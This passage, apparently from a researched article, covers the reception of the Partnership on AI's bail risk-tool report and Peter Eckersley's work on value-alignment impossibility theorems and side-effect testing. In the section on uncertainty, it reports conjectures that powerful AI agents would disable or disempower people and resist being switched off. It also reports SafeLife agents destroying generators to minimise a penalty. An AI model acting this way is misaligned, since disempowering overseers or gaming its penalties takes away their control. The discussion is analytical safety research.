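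This is the best evidence for Ochigame's view that requirements can lend legitimacy to the tools they criticise. Arnold Ventures, which backs the widely used PSA, endorsed the standards, named the points on which the PSA did well and did not propose to withdraw it. But the statement does not show that the Partnership intended this effect, or that any court adopted the PSA as a result. Some of the agreement was also genuine. Publishing a formula is part of Requirement 8, and the Partnership had already noted that Arnold Ventures shared parts of the civil rights groups' position on hearings.

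Other critics thought the report was too harsh on the tools. Will Rinehart of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, told InsideSources that the report did not define bias or fairness and that nobody knew how much scores influenced judges. The complaint about definitions is partly wrong, since the Partnership explained how it used "bias" and why measures of fairness conflict. Rinehart's request for more analysis of the tools' actual effects was a better point. He still called the recommendations "pretty solid".

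The main academic defence of the tools came later, in reply to the Pretrial Justice Institute (PJI), a reform group that had supported their use but changed its mind. In its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*, published on 7 February 2020, PJI said that a year of study and listening had convinced it that there could be no pretrial justice without racial justice. It now held that the tools perpetuated structural racism and could not be part of a fair system. In a later report, quoted in *PJI’s New Anti-RAT Report*, it added that the tools could not accurately predict how people would behave after release.

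Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2022), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, drew on an open letter that answered the institute. They reviewed the evidence on criticisms that the tools predict poorly, are racially biased and increase detention. They argued that the tools can benefit both people of colour and white people when courts use the results. Courts often don't, as in the Utah trial, where judges frequently overrode the PSA. A county that buys a tool will have to use it with judges like these, even if the tool's defenders can blame the judges for the overrides.

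NAPSA, the association that represents pretrial agencies, also kept its position, reaffirming its support for the tools in the same month as the institute's reversal (NAPSA 2020). It cited two decades of research and experience in Washington, D.C., Kentucky and New Jersey, and saw the tools as a way to inform local debate about bias in bail decisions. NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments* (2024) concluded that most studies had found no bias or disparities in the tools, but Atkinson and Casagrande's review suggests the opposite. Such findings depend on which studies a reviewer includes and how the reviewer defines bias.

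The Pretrial Justice Institute changed its position about nine months after the Partnership's report, but the timing is weak evidence that the report influenced it. The institute gave reasons that civil rights groups had been giving for years. *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* dates the growth of the "abolitionist" position to the three years before December 2019, so the movement was well under way when the report appeared. Not all reformers joined it. The *Joint Statement Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), revised a month before the report, left the choice to local defence lawyers and affected communities.

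### The end of S.B. 10

California's voters rejected S.B. 10 in November 2020, so it never took effect and the state kept cash bail. The bail bonds industry had opposed the law to protect its business, and Human Rights Watch because it wanted stronger protection for defendants. Voters could have rejected the law for either reason, so the result is weak evidence of whether they accepted the Partnership's criticisms.

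The Partnership had argued that governments did not have to choose between cash bail and algorithms. The referendum offered only those two options, so voters who preferred other reforms could not vote for them.

California's courts kept using risk assessment tools anyway. A 2019 state law, S.B. 36, regulates them. According to the Judicial Council of California (2025), the council must publish an annual report on each pretrial tool, including its accuracy by gender, race and ethnicity and the number of people affected. The tools must also be validated at least every three years. These rules overlap with the Partnership's demand for regular published audits, but that does not show that legislators took them from the report. The rules also don't solve the problem behind Requirement 1, because a tool can pass repeated validation against arrest records that misrepresent crime.

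### PATTERN and the pandemic

The First Step Act led to a new federal tool called PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The Justice Department released it in the summer of 2019 and updated it in January 2020 (Cyphert 2020, *Reprogramming Recidivism*). It was mainly meant to help decide who could earn early release, but the government soon used it for another purpose too.

On 26 March 2020 Attorney General William Barr told the Bureau of Prisons how to choose prisoners for transfer to home confinement during the COVID-19 pandemic. Prisoners with a PATTERN risk score above "minimum" would not get priority. The Partnership on AI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse* reported that an earlier version of the tool had given a "minimum" score to 7 per cent of black men and 30 per cent of white men.

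A week later, Upturn (2020) and other civil rights groups signed a letter that "categorically" rejected any recidivism tool as a reason to leave vulnerable people in prison. The Partnership's researchers, Fogliato, Xiang and Chouldechova (2020), responded on 30 April in *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used*, where they argued that the tool did not suit this decision. Its developers had not tested it on people sent home early in their sentences, or under pandemic conditions. It ignored illness, so a young prisoner with diabetes and a record of minor offences could lose priority. A prisoner with the lowest violence score could also lose priority because of a higher general score, which mostly reflected less serious crimes.

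This objection applied the Partnership's earlier warning that validating a tool for one purpose is little evidence that it works for another. It was narrower than Upturn's objection, because the Partnership allowed that PATTERN might still be useful for its intended purpose of guiding programmes to reduce reoffending. At the time of the brief, the bureau had moved 1,576 prisoners to home confinement, just over 1 per cent of the federal prison population.

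The racial disparities persisted after the emergency. In May 2022 the Justice Department was still reviewing the tool for bias, according to The Regulatory Review's *Addressing an Algorithmic PATTERN of Bias* (2022). The department expected that one new version would "neither exacerbate nor solve these racial bias issues", according to NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners*. The score still mattered because only minimum- and low-risk prisoners could use their credits for early release.

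### Law and practice in 2025 and 2026

*An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a RAND study for the Council on Criminal Justice, describes risk assessment tools as the most mature and widely deployed type of AI in the criminal justice system. Courts generally treat the scores as advice, which is consistent with the Partnership's principle that a score should not decide detention alone. But *Loomis* had imposed a similar limit on sentencing in Wisconsin before the Partnership published its report, so current practice is not evidence that courts followed the Partnership.

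Warren and colleagues recommend that agencies not expand the tools until they have reliable audits, human oversight and a way for people to seek redress. They also want courts to disclose any use of AI in their findings and give defence lawyers full access to it. Others would go further. The Center for Justice Innovation's *A Line in the Sand* (2025) called for a moratorium on any use of AI in criminal justice that affects people's liberty. Bryant's *AI Use in the Criminal Justice and Immigration Systems Requires Strong Safeguards* (2026), from the Vera Institute of Justice, argued that agencies should use AI only to reduce incarceration. This would allow the automatic release that the Partnership thought reasonable, but not a score that increases the number of people in jail.

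A dispute over California's Assembly Bill 1018 raised the question of who would pay for better tools. The bill would regulate automated systems that make or influence important decisions. In August 2025, the Judicial Council of California opposed it unless legislators exempted the courts. The council estimated that compliance across all the courts' automated tools would cost $200 million to $300 million a year. It wrote that the nonprofits, universities and state agencies that developed the pretrial tools had neither the money nor the financial motive to comply. The council's *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) warned that losing the tools would keep defendants in jail for longer.

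The council had an interest in avoiding the expense, and it compared the tools only with current court procedures, not with other reforms. Still, its account gives reason to doubt that the tools will be improved. If their developers can't afford this bill's requirements, they are unlikely to pay for the new data collection that the Partnership considered necessary.

Legislators narrowed the bill in August 2026. The new version no longer required detailed impact assessments or third-party audits, according to *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) by OCBC, a business group that still opposed the bill. CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026) lists the bill as awaiting a vote in the second chamber on 30 August.

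## How Eckersley linked fairness to long-term AI safety

The Partnership on AI's announcement of Eckersley's appointment mentioned his interest in how to "translate ethical and safety concerns into mathematical constraints". Different researchers usually worked on these two kinds of concern. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes how research on AI's effects tended to cluster into "near-term" work on existing and imminent applications and "long-term" work on the existential risks of human-level AI. Research on bail scores belongs to the near-term group.

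Eckersley also had ties to work on long-term AI safety. He had served on the board of the US branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many prioritize risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Peter Eckersley, Chief Computer Scientist, and Dr. Jeremy Gillula, Staff Technologist* (2016) records that the grant-maker consulted him and an EFF colleague about policy for long-term AI outcomes. In another conversation, Open Philanthropy asked him which computer security problems might take decades to study and become important only once AI was much more capable.

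### Principles that no ranking can satisfy

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* went online on 31 December 2018, while the Partnership was preparing its report on bail. Its subtitle is "or why your AGI should not have a utility function". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Eckersley had presented the work as a poster at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference, so the main idea predates his job at the Partnership.

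A utility function is one kind of objective function. It gives every possible outcome a number, and the system looks for the action that leads to the highest number. The numbers put outcomes in a single order, so if B scores higher than A, and C scores higher than B, then C must score higher than A.

Ethical principles don't always fit into such an order. Eckersley took his main examples from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. A version of the philosopher Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox shows the difficulty. It uses invented welfare figures, where 100 is an excellent life and anything from 1 to 3 is a life barely worth living.

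| Outcome | Who exists | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people | 100 each |
| B | The same 1 million, plus 99 million others | 101 each for the original million, 1 each for the others |
| C | 100 million people | 3 each |

Three plausible principles apply:

- **Addition.** An outcome is better if everyone who already exists gains and the extra people have lives worth living. B is therefore better than A.
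- **Equality.** For the same number of people, a larger total shared equally is better than a smaller total shared unequally. C is therefore better than B, because its total is 300 million against 200 million.
- **Quality.** Excellent lives for a million people are better than barely worthwhile lives for any number. A is therefore better than C.

The preferences now run in a circle, so no set of numbers can represent them. Rejecting one of the principles would break the circle, but philosophers don't agree on which to reject. Eckersley worried about systems that make high-stakes decisions about people, such as medical software, autonomous weapons and "rigidly rule-based" bureaucracies, because their designers would have to settle the question and build the answer in. He concluded that such systems should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. He told MIT Technology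 Review that it was "actually inappropriate—perhaps dangerous" to describe one's ethics in a single function.

### Unranked and probabilistic preferences

One of his remedies is a partial order, which leaves some outcomes unranked. Eckersley's theorem on partial orders requires the system to leave at least two comparisons open to avoid contradicting any principle. If it drops only the comparison between A and C, it still ranks C above B and B above A. C must then rank above A, which contradicts the quality principle. The system could instead rank B above A and leave C uncompared with either.

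The other remedy is to keep several complete rankings and give each a probability. Three of the six possible rankings of A, B and C break one principle each, and the other three break two each.

| Ranking, best to worst | Principle broken |
|---|---|
| C, B, A | Quality |
| A, C, B | Addition |
| B, A, C | Equality |

If the system gives each of these three rankings a probability of one third, it breaks each principle with a probability of one third. It can reduce the chance of breaking the quality principle to 10 per cent by giving "C, B, A" that probability, but the other 90 per cent must then go to rankings that break addition or equality.

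The same limit applies to any number of principles, n, that cannot all hold at once. Let p₁ be the probability that the system's ranking breaks principle 1, p₂ the probability that it breaks principle 2, and so on. Every ranking breaks at least one principle, so

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≥ 1

If all of these probabilities were below 1/n, they would add up to less than 1. At least one must therefore be 1/n or more, as Eckersley's theorem states. The true minimum can be higher. If three of six principles already conflict with each other, the system must break one of those three with a probability of at least a third, rather than a sixth.

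The probabilities are useful only if the system keeps the rankings separate. If a designer turns each ranking into numerical scores and has the system maximise their weighted average, that average is itself an objective function. It puts A, B and C in one order and always violates at least one principle.

### From medical choices to risk scores

Eckersley proposed that a system with uncertain objectives "hand the dilemma back to the humans". In a medical example he gave MIT Technology Review, the software could offer three treatments instead of recommending one. One would maximise the patient's lifespan, one would minimise suffering and one would minimise cost. People would see the trade-offs of each option and choose.

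The Partnership on AI made a similar suggestion about risk scores. Because measures of fairness usually conflict, it thought a developer could reasonably apply several bias corrections and compare the results. A court would then have a range of predictions for each defendant. The range in Requirement 5 comes from limited data, but this one comes from disagreement about fairness, so collecting more records of the same kind would not necessarily narrow it.

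Suppose a court automatically releases anyone whose risk of rearrest is below 25 per cent. One defendant scores 10 per cent under one fairness correction and 14 per cent under another, so the defendant is released under either. A second defendant scores 22 and 31 per cent, so automatic release depends on which correction is used. Only in cases like the second, the tool could report that the answer depends on the definition of fairness and leave the decision to a hearing.

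Eckersley made part of this link himself, in a paper that mentions risk assessment tools and cites the proofs that measures of fairness conflict. The closer comparison with the Partnership's suggestion is an inference, because the report is unsigned and does not attribute the idea to anyone. The report also mentioned cost-benefit analyses that place an explicit value on avoiding unequal effects. Such an analysis can combine liberty, safety and fairness into one total, which Eckersley advised against, so the report did not simply apply his paper.

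The parallel holds in that no design can meet every attractive requirement, and someone has to decide which to give up. The argument for the 1/n limit also applies to fairness. If a court chose at random among tools that each fail at least one of n fairness conditions, at least one particular condition would have a 1/n or greater chance of being broken. But fairness conditions can fail by a little or a lot, whereas a ranking either puts C above A or doesn't. A gap of one percentage point in false positive rates matters much less than a gap of 50, and the Partnership advised avoiding the extreme cases.

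The two conflicts also have different causes. The fairness conflict depends on unequal base rates and imperfect prediction, so better data might reduce it. The conflict between A, B and C would remain even if everyone knew each person's welfare exactly. And bail courts never have to choose how many people will exist. The theorems of population ethics are therefore an analogy for the fairness problem and prove nothing about risk scores.

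### Who decides, and whether they understand the options

An obvious objection to Eckersley's method is that a judge must still decide whether to jail the defendant. If the principles conflict, the judge's choices will eventually violate one of them too. The method makes the conflict visible and lets a person settle it, but it doesn't remove it.

It also matters who makes the choice. In the medical example, the patient could choose between a longer life and less pain, and would live with the result. In court, the judge would choose between corrections, but the defendant would go to jail. Requirement 7 assigns many such choices to policymakers, who are at least answerable to voters.

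The Partnership on AI itself doubted that judges would understand several scores. In a footnote, it imagined scores labeled "most accurate prediction" and "demographic parity" side by side (demographic parity means that predictions do not vary with a protected trait such as race). It suggested that if judges could not respond to these appropriately, policymakers or government experts should choose the correction instead. A judge given several scores could also cite whichever one supported a decision already made.

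Some systems also act too quickly or too often to consult anyone. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told MIT Technology Review that nobody can understand the whole stock market or a military response system, so people will have to give up some control to machines. Carla Gomes of Cornell University, who was using similar techniques to assess dams in the Amazon basin, called Eckersley's approach "an important step in the right direction", but said that the overall problem would take a body of research. Dams supply clean energy but damage rivers and wildlife, and planning one takes years, so people have plenty of time to compare options.

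*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), another project from Eckersley's time at the Partnership, examined who gets to see how a model works. Eckersley was the last of its ten authors. The paper drew on interviews with roughly 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so discussed how their organisations had used these tools, mostly to explain individual predictions.

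The most common method estimated how much each input had contributed to a prediction. The main users were the engineers who had built the models and wanted to find faults in them. Bhatt and colleagues described eight deployments in detail. Engineers were the audience in five, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in the other three. None was designed mainly for the people the predictions affected.

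An insurer had tried to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and often picked out drivers who resembled nobody else. Other organisations worried that explanations could reveal private data or describe a correlation that had nothing to do with the real cause.

Most of the organisations that had used the tools were members of the Partnership, so the sample may not represent the industry. None of the eight deployments was in a court. But the findings give reason to doubt that a defendant could easily use an explanation to challenge a score. They also matter for Eckersley's proposal, because people can choose between options only if the system can explain them. Bhatt and colleagues recommended first asking intended users what they would need in order to understand, trust or contest a prediction, and then choosing a method.

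### Uncertainty and side effects

Eckersley thought that uncertainty about objectives might also make very powerful AI safer. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) quotes his observation that most worries about aligning future AGI with human values come from the risk of "instrumental convergence". This is the tendency of systems with different final goals to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources or stopping people from interfering.

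Eckersley ended his paper with two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disable or disempower other agents. The second is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The reasoning is that a system sure of the best outcome has a motive to stop anyone who would bring about a different one, while a system that gives weight to several rankings of outcomes has less of a motive because the other party might be right.

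He did not prove either conjecture, and the one about uncertain agents is open to doubt. Money and computing power help with almost any objective, so an uncertain system also has a reason to acquire them. The exception could also be broad, because a person who can switch a system off threatens nearly any objective it might have. The system would have to treat being switched off as evidence about what people want, not just as an obstacle.

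Smaller unintended consequences are easier to test. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a test environment for reinforcement learning, in which a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The environment is a grid game based on the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three, so a small disturbance can spread a long way.

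The agent earns three points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal area and one for each red cell it removes. Green patterns are worth no points, but they are fragile and often lie in the agent's way. The setup tests whether the agent learns to leave them alone without being told to. An explicit penalty for damaging green cells would defeat the purpose, since designers of real systems can't list every harm in advance.

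To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley ran a copy of each board in which the agent did nothing. They followed both boards for another 1,000 steps, averaged the positions of the green cells and calculated how far the cells would have to move to turn one average into the other. A perfectly safe agent scores zero. Comparing the final board with its starting state would be simpler, but it would count changes that would have happened anyway against the agent.

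Agents trained only on reward became competent within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent early in training, as they stopped wandering about, but further improvement at the task did not make them safer. Wainwright and Eckersley then penalised agents for every cell that differed from its starting state. A moderate penalty helped somewhat on static boards, and a large one led agents to do almost nothing. The penalty worked badly on boards with cells that generated new life at random. Some agents destroyed the generators, since this kept the board closer to its starting state.

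Wainwright and Eckersley expected a trade-off between safety and performance. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, found that it was not inevitable. They gave the agent an extra goal, generated automatically and unrelated to the task, and penalised actions that changed its ability to achieve that goal:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

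Q is how well the agent could go on to achieve the extra goal, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Destroying a pattern tends to limit what the agent can do later, whatever its goal, so the penalty discourages it. On boards with random generators, the method earned 111 per cent of the ordinary agent's reward with 39 per cent of the side effects. It did less well elsewhere, cutting side effects by only about a quarter in a removal task. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the boards used in training, which are easier than new ones. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) instead trained a separate safety agent on SafeLife's side-effect signal and tested on new boards.

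Eckersley connected this research with bail in a 2019 workshop talk, *Creating constructive change and avoiding unintended consequences from machine learning*. Its abstract gives two case studies, risk assessment tools in US courts and the side effects of optimisation in "high-stakes technical and bureaucratic" systems. Both involve harm that an objective leaves out. A tool built to predict rearrest does not count the job that a wrongly detained person loses. SafeLife's designers can rerun a board without the agent, but that comparison is impossible for a detained defendant. The closest substitute is a randomised trial like the one in Dane County, which can estimate average effects but cannot show what would have happened to a particular person.

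### The AI Objectives Institute and later research

Eckersley later extended the argument to the economy at the AI Objectives Institute. In an online discussion, he described some bad market outcomes as the result of "missing components of the objective function" that markets optimise. Pollution that no company pays for would be an example. He did not conclude that governments should dismantle markets. Taxes, subsidies and regulations can also backfire through Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. He called such failures "deeply analogous to AI safety failures". A law requiring courts to use risk scores could fail in this way if courts came to treat a low predicted rate of rearrest as the goal, though Eckersley did not give that example.

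The institute kept this broad scope after his death. Its fundraising page, *Ai Objectives Institute*, lists AI, markets and bureaucracies as systems it wants to direct towards human interests. In *The problem with the word alignment*, Grietzer (2024) wrote on the institute's behalf that the usual concept of "AI alignment" creates bias and confusion.

Some newer research links fairness and safety more closely. In June 2026, LaCroix presented a theory of alignment at FAccT, the leading conference on fairness in computing. LaCroix argued that a system can go wrong because its objective is a poor substitute for the real aim, because people can't see what it is doing, or because it serves some people at others' expense. Predictive policing can fail in all three ways. The software learns from biased arrest records, the bias is hard to see, and the communities it affects most have the least power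 to correct it. LaCroix therefore sees alignment as mainly a matter of governance. Eckersley's remedy doesn't fully address this problem, because a system can be uncertain about its objectives and still leave the choice with the wrong person.

Mathematical work on the limits of alignment has also continued. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarises two papers for the AAAI conference in January 2026. One proves lower bounds on how difficult alignment is, even in the best case, and finds that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable. These bounds concern the effort needed even when a solution exists, unlike Eckersley's theorems, which are about principles that contradict each other. Both results count against trying to build a complete account of human values into one system.

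People working on near-term and long-term AI risks still have different priorities. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on present and near-future harms, took long-term risks seriously but objected that AGI gets too much attention while highly capable existing models already need urgent governance. It also found gaps in effective altruism, a movement Eckersley had been involved in, when people apply its ideas to the social and political effects of AI.
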